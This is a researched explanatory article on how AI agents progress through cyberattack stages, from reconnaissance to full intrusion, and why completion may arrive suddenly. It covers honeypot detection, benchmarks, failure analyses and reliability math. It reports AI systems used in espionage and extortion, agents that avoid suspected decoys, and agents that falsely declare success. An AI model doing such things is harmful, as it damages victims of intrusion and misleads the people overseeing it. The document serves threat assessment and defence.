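# How AI agents move from reconnaissance to complete cyberattacks, and why the timing is hard to predict

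## The stages of a cyberattack and the question of timing

A cyberattack on an organisation usually has several stages. An intruder has to choose and study a target, get into one of its computers, move from there to the machines that matter, and then steal the data, lock the files or do whatever else the attack was for. For decades people did this work, using software for particular steps. AI agents, which are language models that operate software tools by themselves, have begun to take over parts of it. In late 2024 researchers detected a handful of them probing servers on the open internet. By spring 2026 the best models could complete a whole simulated intrusion without help. How soon criminals will use agents for complete attacks, and how much warning anyone will get, is still disputed.

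### The stages

An attack chain is the ordered set of stages an intruder must complete, from studying a target to reaching the goal. The best-known version comes from the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the phrase "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, where it covers the steps from finding a target to assessing the damage, and where one failed step interrupts the whole process. They had well-funded spies in mind, the sort who keep at one target for years, and they wrote for defenders, who need to stop an intruder at only one stage. Their chain has seven phases:

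1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets, for instance by collecting email addresses from public websites.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packs malicious code, and a means of triggering it, into something deliverable such as a document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, most often (in what Lockheed Martin saw between 2004 and 2010) by email attachment, website or USB stick.
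4. Exploitation: the code runs, usually through a flaw in some piece of software, sometimes because a user opens the wrong thing.
5. Installation: the intruder leaves a lasting way back in.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine contacts a server that the intruder runs, which opens a channel for instructions.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what the attack was for, typically copying data out, or else uses the machine as a stepping stone to others.

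In describing the command and control stage, Hutchins and colleagues noted that these groups' malware needed manual work, and that the channel gave intruders "hands on the keyboard" inside the network. Viruses and worms had attacked automatically long before 2011. But they repeat one routine on every machine they reach, so a single patch or shared signature can stop every copy, as Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out in a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. An intrusion that adapted to what it found needed a person, and AI agents are the first software that might be able to carry one out alone.

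MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, started its ATT&CK catalogue in 2013. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its researchers were testing whether data from ordinary computers could reveal intruders already inside a Windows network, and they needed a common vocabulary for describing intruders' behaviour. ATT&CK sorts this behaviour into tactics, which are the reasons for an action, and techniques, which are the ways of carrying it out. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 222 techniques for company networks in the April 2026 release. MITRE draws mainly on published reports of real incidents, so the catalogue is a rough record of what investigators have seen attackers do. According to MITRE's release notes, the October 2026 release adds an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and techniques that use AI.

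Lockheed Martin's scheme puts most of what happens after the break-in into its last phase. ATT&CK divides that activity more finely, and several of its terms come up often in discussions of AI agents. Initial access is the first entry into a target's systems, roughly equivalent to delivery and exploitation combined. Credential access means obtaining account names and passwords. Privilege escalation means gaining rights that the first compromised account lacked. Lateral movement means moving from the first compromised machine to others in the same network, and exfiltration means copying data out.

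The usual criticism of the kill chain is that real attacks do not follow a fixed sequence. MITRE leaves its own tactics unordered because an intruder's aims change during an operation and some tactics may never occur. Someone with a stolen password can skip weaponization and exploitation, and someone who already works for the victim does not need to break in. Lateral movement requires the intruder to repeat reconnaissance inside the network, perhaps once for every new machine. In 2017 Paul Pols tried to fix the model with a "unified" kill chain of 18 phases that may occur in an attack.

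This criticism is especially relevant to AI agents. If an attack can return to earlier phases, one failed step need not end it, but the agent has to notice the failure and find another approach. A numbered list of phases does not capture that skill.

### Agents, tests and the people behind them

An AI agent works in a loop. The model issues a command through a software tool, reads the output, and uses it to choose the next command. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named this ability as one of the factors behind an espionage campaign it uncovered in 2025. Schneier on Security's *AI as Cyberattacker* reprints a passage in which Anthropic says that such features were missing or at an early stage only a year earlier.

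A model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, can determine whether an attack succeeds. AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* cites tests in which language models with a toolkit named Incalmo took over five of ten practice networks completely and four more in part. Without the toolkit, the models failed almost entirely. A claim that a model cannot carry out an attack therefore applies only to that model in a given scaffold.

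Researchers test these abilities in two main settings. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle in which the solver uses one or a few skills to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. A cyber range is a simulated network for attempting a multi-stage attack, with several machines and some dead ends. A model that does well on puzzles may still do poorly on a range, where it must also work out which problem to work on next. In both settings, the tester sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or part of one). The budget is a rough measure of the computing used. A model that fails with a small budget might succeed with a larger one.

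The phrase "AI-powered attack" obscures how much a person still does. TechRadar's *When the attacker has no human left to catch* observes that for years the phrase mostly meant a human using AI to write better phishing emails or scan for weaknesses faster. In that arrangement, a person carries out the attack with advice from AI.

An attacker who delegates more lets an agent carry out whole stages but still approves the important steps, as in the campaign that Anthropic uncovered. A group that the company judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to target about thirty organisations. According to figures repeated by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. A security researcher quoted by AI Risk Explorer called the attack "still gated by human reasoning in key decision boundaries".

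End-to-end autonomy is a stricter standard. It requires the agent to complete every stage with no human decisions after the first instruction. An agent that does ninety percent of the work may not meet it, because a human may still be making decisions. If a person must approve each move from one stage to the next, the number of attacks that can run at once depends on that person's working hours. By October 2026, Forlini (2026) was describing hackers as "AI agent babysitters" in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, which suggests that they watch more than they approve. Outsiders will often struggle to tell whether a human is approving an agent's moves or only watching, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that an agent that pauses at decision points may have a human reviewing its output.

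### A decoy server and two predictions

In spring 2025, MIT Technology Review reported on an experiment by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI systems. Palisade had set up honeypots, servers used as bait, to attract AI agents. A honeypot looks worth attacking but has no legitimate users, so any visitor is suspect. Mittelsteadt and colleagues trace the technique back at least to 1986, when Clifford Stoll used planted material to track a West German hacker in the network of the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Palisade wanted to identify the rare visitor controlled by a language model, which was difficult because nearly all visitors to a honeypot are simple bots.

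To detect AI agents among intruders, Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, added two tests to an existing honeypot program that imitates a server with remote login. For the first test, they planted text where an intruder would look, asking a language model to take some unusual action. Simple bots ignore such a request because they do not understand language, while an agent reads everything on the screen and may comply. A curious human may also comply, so the second test timed the replies. In trials with agents the researchers had built themselves, answers typically came within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read and type. Timing alone could not have identified agents, because ordinary bots answer just as fast. The researchers classified a visitor that passed the text test as a potential agent, and one that passed both tests as a confirmed agent.

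The honeypot ran at ten internet addresses in various countries and was set up so that the search engines hackers use would list it. In the approximately three months to January 2025, it recorded 8,130,731 attempted interactions and eight potential AI agents. At least one of the eight was probably a person, because more than ten seconds often passed between that visitor's commands.

The later figures are odder, because the rate of potential agents if anything fell during the months in which Anthropic found an agent doing most of the work in a real espionage campaign. A December 2025 copy of the public dashboard for Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* shows 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed. The 14 detections came from seven addresses, and three of those addresses account for ten detections, none of them confirmed. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that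 by early 2026 the total had passed 21 million interactions, with both agent counts unchanged. That works out at about one potential agent per million interactions in the first three months, six in the next eight and a half million, and none in the four million or so after that.

The honeypot could miss many agents, so its results don't show that agents were becoming rarer. Reworr and Volkov warned that they saw a narrow slice of internet traffic, that attackers with better targets would not bother with a cheap exposed server, and that their method looks only for fully autonomous agents. An attacker could target thirty chosen organisations without ever connecting to the honeypot. Some agents may also avoid it deliberately, since *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a paper on identifying the models behind attacks, mentions attack agents that skip machines they suspect are decoys. The results are decent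 evidence that agents had not joined the mass of indiscriminate scanning by early 2026. They provide little evidence about targeted attacks, and none about whether an agent could finish an attack chain, because a visitor can get no further than a fake server.

In 2025, Vincenzo Ciancaglini, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, told MIT Technology Review that agents were attempting reconnaissance, but nobody knew when they would be able to carry out every stage of an attack. He could imagine criminals moving from simple agent-run attacks to complex ones as the technology matured, but he thought an overnight explosion in criminal use was just as possible. Trend Micro has since made a case that automation will happen slowly.

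On the gradual path, investigators would see agents used first for reconnaissance, then for break-ins, then deeper inside networks, and defenders could prepare for each stage after watching the one before. In a sudden jump, criminal use would rise sharply within weeks or months, and incident reports would describe the change after it had happened. Ciancaglini's uncertainty was reasonable when he spoke, but only six months later Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) said that agents were improving at every phase of an attack, "faster than most of us expected", and could already link phases.

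### Three dates

Much of the confusion over timing comes from conflating three dates: when a model can complete an attack, when somebody first uses one to do so, and when many criminals do. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (November 2025) reported that experts had put fully autonomous attacks 12 to 18 months away, and said Anthropic's discovery had shortened that timeline. But people took part in the campaign Anthropic discovered, so it was strong evidence of how much attackers would delegate to AI and weaker evidence of full autonomy.

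Researchers can date ability more easily than the other two, because they can test for it. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute found that two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could each complete all 32 steps of a simulated network intrusion. The institute stressed that the result covers only small and weakly defended networks, as Mittelsteadt and colleagues note. A test also gives only the latest possible date for an ability, because the models might have completed the intrusion earlier if someone had tested them with a better scaffold or a bigger budget.

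The date of the first complete cyberattack by an AI agent depends on how strictly one defines "complete." Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) discussed JadePuffer, an extortion case that the security company Sysdig had uncovered. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, found some of the details questionable because the AI may have invented the bitcoin address and had not encrypted the victim's data in a way that allowed recovery. If Walton is right about the address, the attack could damage its victim and still earn its operator nothing, so it is debatable whether it counts as complete. A month later, TechRadar reported that an autonomous agent had carried out an intrusion into a major AI infrastructure platform from start to finish.

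Ciancaglini's two predictions were about widespread criminal use, for which the evidence is thinnest. Experts told Axios that hackers compare models on forums and trade ways of misusing them, and that underground markets sell altered models. In November 2026 Google warned of an "inflection point" in the hacking threat, which *Agentic AI frameworks push hacking threat to ‘inflection point,’ Google warns* (Geller, 2026) connects with a new generation of automated tools. These reports suggest that criminals want such tools and that people are supplying them. A count of attacks would be stronger evidence, but Mittelsteadt and colleagues complained in May 2026 that policymakers had no empirical basis for one. Palisade confirmed three agents in 21 million attempts, which shows how hard such a count is to produce.

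## What each stage asks of an AI agent

Each stage of an attack uses what the previous one produced, so an agent has to be competent at every stage and carry the right facts from each stage to the next. Most of the evidence on how agents perform comes from penetration testing, in which security specialists, with the owner's permission, attack a system to find its weaknesses. Researchers have been building agents for this work since about 2023, and several groups have examined why runs failed.

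### Reconnaissance and initial access

An agent doing reconnaissance may start with little more than an organisation's name. It collects what it can find about the staff, software and internet-facing machines, and has to judge which of perhaps several hundred details matter. It should pass on a short list of possible ways in, with some indication of how reliable each one is.

Agents can explore too little or too much before they attack. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 200 failed runs by five penetration-testing agents. In 16 percent of the failures, the agent committed to one route before exploring enough and missed easier ones. In another 12 percent, it kept gathering information and never acted on it.

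Even so, reconnaissance was the natural place for agents to start. Much of the information is public, so an agent can get it without breaking into anything. Mistakes do little harm, since an agent that misidentifies a server has wasted only a few queries. Probing a machine leaves traces, but servers on the open internet receive so many automated probes that one more is unlikely to alarm anyone. The agent can repeat the same work on thousands of targets. A partial result is still useful, because someone who gets four good leads out of a possible ten can start on those four.

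The misuse Google has observed fits this explanation. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) lists tasks that attackers had asked AI models to do. The reconnaissance tasks are mostly research, such as reading about published vulnerabilities or finding out who works at a target.

After the break-in, most of these advantages disappear. A failed command may return an ambiguous message or nothing at all. One clumsy action can trigger an alarm and end the attempt, and the attacker may gain nothing from a partial intrusion. The agent also can't use a password it found two hours earlier if it gets one character wrong or loses track of which account it belongs to.

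For initial access, the agent has to match one of the openings on its list to a method that works on that particular system. It must then pass on a stable connection and an accurate record of which machine it controls, and through which account. Many failures at this stage are ordinary. *MazeRunner* (2026) sorts the failures of penetration-testing agents into five classes. One covers attack code that doesn't run or doesn't suit the target, and another covers failure to find the right information about a known weakness. Deng and colleagues attribute 42 percent of the failures in their study to gaps in tools or knowledge. Typically the agent described the right approach and then issued a malformed command. Such gaps are fairly easy to close. When the researchers gave one agent the missing documentation for its tools, its completion rate on 104 web-security tasks rose from 27 to 38 percent.

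An agent that tries to gain access by deceiving an employee has to keep up a believable story over several messages and change its approach if the employee becomes suspicious. For this reason, *CyScenarioBench*, a test of multi-stage attacks from Irregular, a company that assesses the hacking abilities of AI models, includes simulated employees, some warier than others.

### Inside the network

The first account an intruder controls usually has few rights. To gain more, the agent has to read through a lot of output about the machine's configuration and notice the one detail that matters. It then has to pass on the new credentials and specify exactly what they give access to.

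*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares an older agent with a newer one on two deliberately vulnerable practice machines. The older agent failed all three attempts, finishing about half of the 14 subtasks each time. In one attempt it could run its own commands on the machine but never found the chain of credentials that led to full control, and it spent roughly ten cycles repeating a password-guessing routine. The newer agent took full control in all 12 trials, in less than half an hour on average and for between three and six dollars. The sample is small and each target was a single machine, but the results suggest that privilege escalation on one weak computer is no longer much of an obstacle.

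Lateral movement requires more of an agent, which starts with some credentials and a partial map of the network. According to Irregular, it must work out which credentials work on which machines, when to move to another machine and when to explore the current one further, and how to avoid alerting whoever is monitoring. The map changes with every machine the agent takes over, so it has to pass on an updated version each time.

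In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) studied this stage for the Canadian AI Safety Institute by running six models through two scenarios in a simulated company network. They found that the agents struggled mainly with credentials and lateral movement. The agents repeatedly assumed that one user's credentials would work for another. When the credentials failed, the agents often switched tools but kept the same assumption. In the harder scenario, no agent reached the last three of ten subtasks, even when given a human expert's list of subtasks.

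The conditions favoured the agents because nobody was defending the network. The researchers also analysed only the best run for each combination of model and setting, so the average run was presumably worse. But the models they compared most closely, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, were about a year old by the end of 2026, which is a long time in this field.

At the last stage, the agent has access to the machines that matter and must decide what is worth taking, when it has enough, and how the attacker will benefit. Models were making such decisions for criminals by the summer of 2025. Schneier on Security describes an extortion campaign, reported by Anthropic that August, in which Claude worked out which data to steal and how much money to demand.

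The typical failure at this stage is that the agent wrongly concludes it has succeeded. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent can confirm success by finding a hidden piece of text, but a real victim's network contains no such flag. Even a botched extortion, as JadePuffer may have been, could look complete in the agent's own log.

### The abilities that join the stages

An agent can be good at every stage and still fail to complete an attack. According to Irregular, models commonly do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or repair their own earlier mistakes. The causes of failure also change as tasks need more steps. In the runs that Deng and colleagues studied, better tools would have fixed 68 percent of the failures on tasks that needed one to three steps. On a practice network of five machines, where an attack needed five to ten steps, 79 percent of the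 failures came from planning or memory, and better tools would not have fixed them.

The most basic of these abilities is keeping track of what the agent has found, what it controls and what it has already tried. Deng and colleagues found that lost information, such as a password discovered early and gone by the time the agent needed it, accounted for 18 percent of all failures, more than any other planning or memory problem. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) describes an agent that mistook its own machine for the target and searched it for the flag. That agent's failed runs ended after about 33 of the 40 allowed rounds on average, so its failures did not come from running out of time.

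Planning means working out what has to be true before each step can succeed. *Autonomous Adversary* (Mamun, Gaber and colleagues, 2026), which describes an earlier version of the Canadian system, reports that performance dropped steeply wherever one stage depended on another, especially where the agent needed new credentials. The agents could complete whole chains when they had tightly specified tasks and a structured memory. The researchers compared them to junior staff who follow explicit instructions.

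The later Canadian study compared three settings to try to separate planning from execution. In one, a human expert supplied the subtasks. In another, the model wrote its own, and in the third it had only the objective and what it could observe. Five other language models then classified the main cause of trouble in each log. In the easier scenario, they mostly attributed trouble to faulty commands when the expert had written the plan, but to planning for all four of the main models when the models had written it. This is consistent with agents being better at carrying out steps than at arranging them. However, the harder scenario did not show the same pattern, and no human checked the classifications.

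Agents were poor at recovering from errors. Lohrasbi and colleagues counted recovery only when an agent changed its hypothesis, filled in a missing prerequisite, gathered evidence that would settle the question, or adopted a really different strategy. Rewording a command didn't count. In the easier scenario, 5 of 20 judgements were of no meaningful recovery when the expert supplied the plan, compared with 15 of 20 when the model made its own and all 20 under full autonomy. Each set of 20 covers only four runs, so the evidence is weaker than these counts suggest. Claude Opus 4.5 was a clear exception. Working from its own plan, it abandoned a failing way of obtaining credentials, switched to another and reached the objective.

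An agent has to notice a failure before it can recover, and agents tend to judge their own work too leniently. In the Canadian system, a second instance of the same model checked each step. An outside judge scored the checker's explanations for caution on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave 0.92 when the checker had declared a failure but only 0.70 when it had declared a success. Some checkers assumed that a program was working because it had started. Such an error is worse in a chain than in a single task, since every later step relies on access that the agent does not have. These problems are not specific to hacking. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which covers long-running agents in general, also lists premature claims of completion, missing checks and belief in results that the output does not support.

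The last of these abilities is knowing when to abandon a route. A route is worth continuing if it needs three more steps but not if it needs thirty, and Deng and colleagues argue that agents could not tell the difference. They think this weakness explains most of the planning and memory failures. As evidence, they report that the rate of such failures fell from 58 to 27 percent when they added a component that estimates the difficulty of each route. Agents can also give up too soon, and *MazeRunner* has a separate class for those that find a workable route and then drop it.

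### What scaffolds and teams of agents supply

A scaffold can make up for some of these weaknesses. It can store passwords and machine names outside the model's working text, so they aren't lost in a long session. It can also keep a tree of possible routes, mark the ones that have failed, and block the next step until an independent check confirms that the last one worked. The success of the Incalmo toolkit shows how much such support can help.

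Another approach is to divide the work between several agents. One might do the reconnaissance, another the break-in, a third the planning, and a fourth the checking. Each agent then has shorter instructions and less text to keep track of. But facts can be lost or mistakes passed on at each handover, and a checker built on the same model as the agent it checks may miss the same mistakes.

Better models have made some of this support unnecessary. Deng and colleagues tested five scaffolds on the same web tasks. Completion rates ranged from 27 to 39 percent with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and from 40 to 49 percent with GPT-5, so the worst scaffold with the new model beat the best with the old one. According to the researchers, many scaffolds were workarounds for the limits of earlier models. A module that summarises the session matters less once a model can take in a million tokens,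 and dividing roles matters less once a model can follow complicated instructions.

They expected planning across many steps, however, to stay difficult even for stronger models, because they thought the difficulty came from the structure of the task. In February 2026 they concluded that fully autonomous penetration testing was still distant. This now looks too pessimistic. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated intrusion. Irregular's scenarios, which directly test whether a model can join stages together, show the same change. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, did well on single tasks but completed none of the scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27 percent of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 59 percent. Good scaffolds still help, but planning over long chains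 has improved along with the models.

### Google DeepMind's search for the costliest stages

Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could make it much faster, cheaper or easier to complete stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill. They called these stages bottlenecks and concluded that tests should concentrate on them.

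They began with more than 12,000 real cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of breaches that Google's security company Mandiant investigated. From these they chose seven typical attack chains: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, two common attacks on websites, and attacks through flaws unknown to the software's maker. They favoured attacks that were frequent, severe and likely to benefit from AI.

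To find the phases that take the most time and money, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts about thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and the Equifax breach. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least a tenth of the total.

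| Phase | Average share of cost | Attacks (of 13) in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 36% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 18% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 10% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6% | 3 |
| Installation | 3% | 2 |

The figure for actions on objectives falls to 11 percent without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. The whole table is also skewed because the researchers picked attacks with exceptional impact. An ordinary criminal who rents ready-made malware would spend much less on weaponization.

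A stage that adds little to the cost of an attack can also stop an agent. If AI made installation free, a human team would save only about 3 percent, which hardly matters. But an agent working alone has to complete installation, or the attack fails. The framework is therefore a better guide to how much AI helps human attackers than to when AI can replace them.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, on 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs (now called Irregular). Allowed 30 commands per challenge, it solved 11, including 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40 percent on operational security (avoiding detection and identification), 30 percent on developing malware, 11 percent on reconnaissance and 6 percent on exploiting vulnerabilities. It made simple syntax errors, fell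 back on generic strategies and got stuck trying small variations of the same idea. The researchers concluded that it could not give attackers any breakthrough ability.

The test gave the model credit only if it produced the flag. An agent that found most of the relevant facts about a target would have scored zero but still been useful to an attacker. This may explain why agents first appeared in the wild at this stage even though the model scored only 11% on it.

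### The stages that remain hardest

By late 2026 the ranking had reversed. On Irregular's single-task challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100 percent both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 52 percent on evasion, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51 percent. The challenges differ from those of 2025, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the reversal is too large to ignore. Rodriguez and colleagues had suggested that Gemini did relatively well at operational security because those tasks needed fewer long sequences of perfect syntax. Newer models rarely have trouble with syntax, so exploitation has become much easier for them. Evasion requires an agent to judge what an unseen defender will notice, and the agent may discover a mistake only when it loses access.

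Other weaknesses have lasted longer than basic technical ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found the model competent at reconnaissance and initial exploitation, but unreliable at carrying out many kinds of operation from end to end. It did worse on tasks that needed long, consistent reasoning or decisions under time pressure. GPT-6 Astra is clearly better at long scenarios and succeeded at least once in nine out of ten of them, but it failed about four attempts in ten. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

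The best-known tests reveal little about how well AI agents can break into an organisation or avoid detection. The simulated networks in a trends report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) start with the intruder already having access, so they don't measure reconnaissance of a real organisation or the first break-in. They also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had found their own way through a better-secured network in which nobody had planted a route. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching in that test either.

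## Why small gains in reliability can complete a long chain suddenly

An agent that rarely fails at a single step can still fail most of the time when it has to get dozens of steps right in a row, mostly because the chance of failure builds up with each step. For the same reason, a modest improvement at each step can turn an agent that almost never completes an attack into one that often does.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

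Suppose an attack has n steps, and an agent gets one try at each and succeeds with probability p. Suppose also that a single failure ends the attack and that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the next. The chance of completing two steps is then p × p, and the chance of completing all n is pⁿ.

AISI's best-known simulated intrusion has 32 steps, so 32 is a convenient value for n.

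| Success rate per step | Average steps completed before a failure | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

The average number of steps in the middle column is p + p² + … + p³², since an agent completes its tenth step, for example, only if it has succeeded at all ten. As p rises, this average climbs fairly steadily, while the chance of completing the whole chain stays near zero and then rises sharply. Raising reliability from 90 to 98 percent per step multiplies the average by less than three and the chance of completion by fifteen. Real tests show a roughly similar pattern. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the average rose from 16 steps with Claude Opus 4.6 to 22 with Mythos Preview, while complete runs went from none to three in ten.

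As a rule of thumb, halving the error rate raises the chance of completion to roughly its square root, which is larger because the chance is below one. Cutting errors from 10 percent to 5 percent raises completion from 3 percent to 19 percent. Another halving raises it to 44 percent, and a third to 67 percent. The gains in p get smaller each time (5 points, then 2.5, then 1.25), so someone who watched only single-step scores would think progress was levelling off.

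*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task a model can manage. The number of steps at which its success rate falls to s is ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50 percent chance of success, that is about 7 steps for an agent that is 90 percent reliable at each step, 69 at 99 percent, and 693 at 99.9 percent. Sinha and colleagues point out that improvements compound just as errors do, although people usually cite pⁿ as a reason to doubt that language models can do long tasks.

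### Second tries

Real agents can usually retry a failed step, which greatly improves their chance of completing a long chain. An agent that succeeds at each step 70 percent of the time, and has to restart the whole attack after any failure, would complete a 32-step chain about once in 90,000 attempts. If it instead gets three independent tries at each step, it fails a step only when all three tries fail, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent of the time. Its success rate per step rises to 97.3 percent, and its chance of completing the chain rises to about 42 percent. This requires no improvement in the underlying model and an average of only 1.4 tries per step.

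This calculation holds only if the agent notices when it has failed, and agents are often poor at that. A failed attempt must also leave the target unchanged and go unnoticed by anyone else. The most doubtful condition is that the attempts are independent.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks in programming, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Repeated submission raised scores on all five. But models can loop through near-identical answers, so the researchers had to stop a run when another model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent. They also tried splitting the compute between separate attempts, which helped least on tasks where the model works in an environment that keeps its state, as a company network does.

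More direct evidence that failures repeat comes from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. METR has run many agents several times on the same tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis in which the agent succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 percent of these sets of runs. If the runs had been independent, this would have happened in about 60 percent of sets. An agent that has failed a task once is therefore more likely to fail it again than its average score suggests.

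Suppose instead that the agent can never do 5 percent of steps, but succeeds often enough on the others to keep its average at 70 percent. Three tries per step would then give it an 11 percent chance of completing the chain, down from 42 percent. Even unlimited tries would raise that to only 19 percent, the chance that the agent is capable of all 32 steps.

### Uneven steps and missing skills

Steps also differ in difficulty, and for a given average success rate, this unevenness always lowers the chance of completing the chain. If each of 32 steps works 95 percent of the time, the chance of completion is 19 percent. If 30 steps always work and the other two work 20 percent of the time, the average is still 95 percent, but the chance of completion is only 4 percent. This may be why the formula slightly overestimates how often the models that AISI tested complete the chain. With equally difficult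 steps, a model that averages 16 steps per run should complete about two runs in ten, and one that averages 22 should complete four or five. AISI saw none and three, though with so few runs the difference could be luck.

Differences between targets have the opposite effect. If an agent's success rate per step is 99 percent on half of all networks and 91 percent on the other half, its average is again 95 percent. But it completes 39 percent of attacks, nearly all on the easier half. An attacker who doesn't care which company pays can concentrate on that half.

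Attacks also branch, so Irregular builds its scenarios around attack trees, which record what each step depends on and which alternatives exist. A second route gives an agent another chance, which helps more if the route needs a different skill. An agent with a 90 percent success rate per step completes 32 steps 3 percent of the time but ten steps 35 percent of the time, so an agent that learns to find shorter routes can complete far more attacks without getting better at any single step. More information about the task may help in the same way. *RangeFactory* (2026) reports that the model Kimi-K3 completed 15.4 percent of runs across 287 attack chains when it had the least information and 55.7 percent when it had the most.

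The extreme case of unevenness is a step that the agent cannot do at all. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and an agent has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at each one except the twentieth, which it always fails. Its chance of completing the attack is zero, because the chances for all the steps are multiplied together. If a new model, or a new tool in the scaffold, then lets it succeed at the twentieth step nine times in ten, its chance of completing the attack jumps from zero to 66 percent.

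Both this missing-skill model and pⁿ produce sudden completions, but there is more warning under pⁿ because the average number of steps rises well before complete runs become common. With a missing skill at step 20, the average stalls at about 17 steps and can't pass 19, even if the agent keeps improving at everything else. An observer could easily mistake this plateau for a lasting limit. AISI may have seen such a case. An early version of Mythos Preview got stuck in one part of a second simulated network, and AISI later reported that a newer version completed the network in three of ten attempts. This fits the missing-skill model, but gradual improvement on a few hard steps would look much the same.

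### The half-life of an agent

It can be hard to decide what counts as a step in pⁿ. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) avoided this problem by measuring tasks by the time a human would need to do them. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning its chance of failing in the next minute of human-equivalent work stays the same however much it has already done. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, so doubling the length squares the rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

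Ord fitted this curve to METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and found that it did about as well as the more complicated curve METR had used. The curve also makes a testable prediction that the length of task an agent completes 80 percent of the time should be about a third of the length it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reports a wider gap across models, with the 80 percent lengths a sixth to a quarter of the 50 percent lengths.

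In February 2026, Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k. The hazard rate falls over time if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete 35 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. Long attacks would therefore be more feasible than the half-life model suggests, and short tasks would be less reliable. Ord also warned that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of how long a task an agent can do with 99 percent reliability differ by a factor of twenty.

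Zhao showed that one cannot tell from such curves whether the hazard falls during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and ten hours on easy ones, and a benchmark contains equal numbers of each. At ten hours the agent completes 25 percent of tasks, nearly all of them easy. At twenty hours it completes 12.5 percent, whereas the single half-life implied by the ten-hour result would predict about 6 percent. The hazard therefore seems to fall with task length, even though it is constant within each task. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. When Zhao used METR's repeated runs to separate differences between tasks from changes within them, the evidence for a falling hazard disappeared, and for some leading models the results suggested a rising one.

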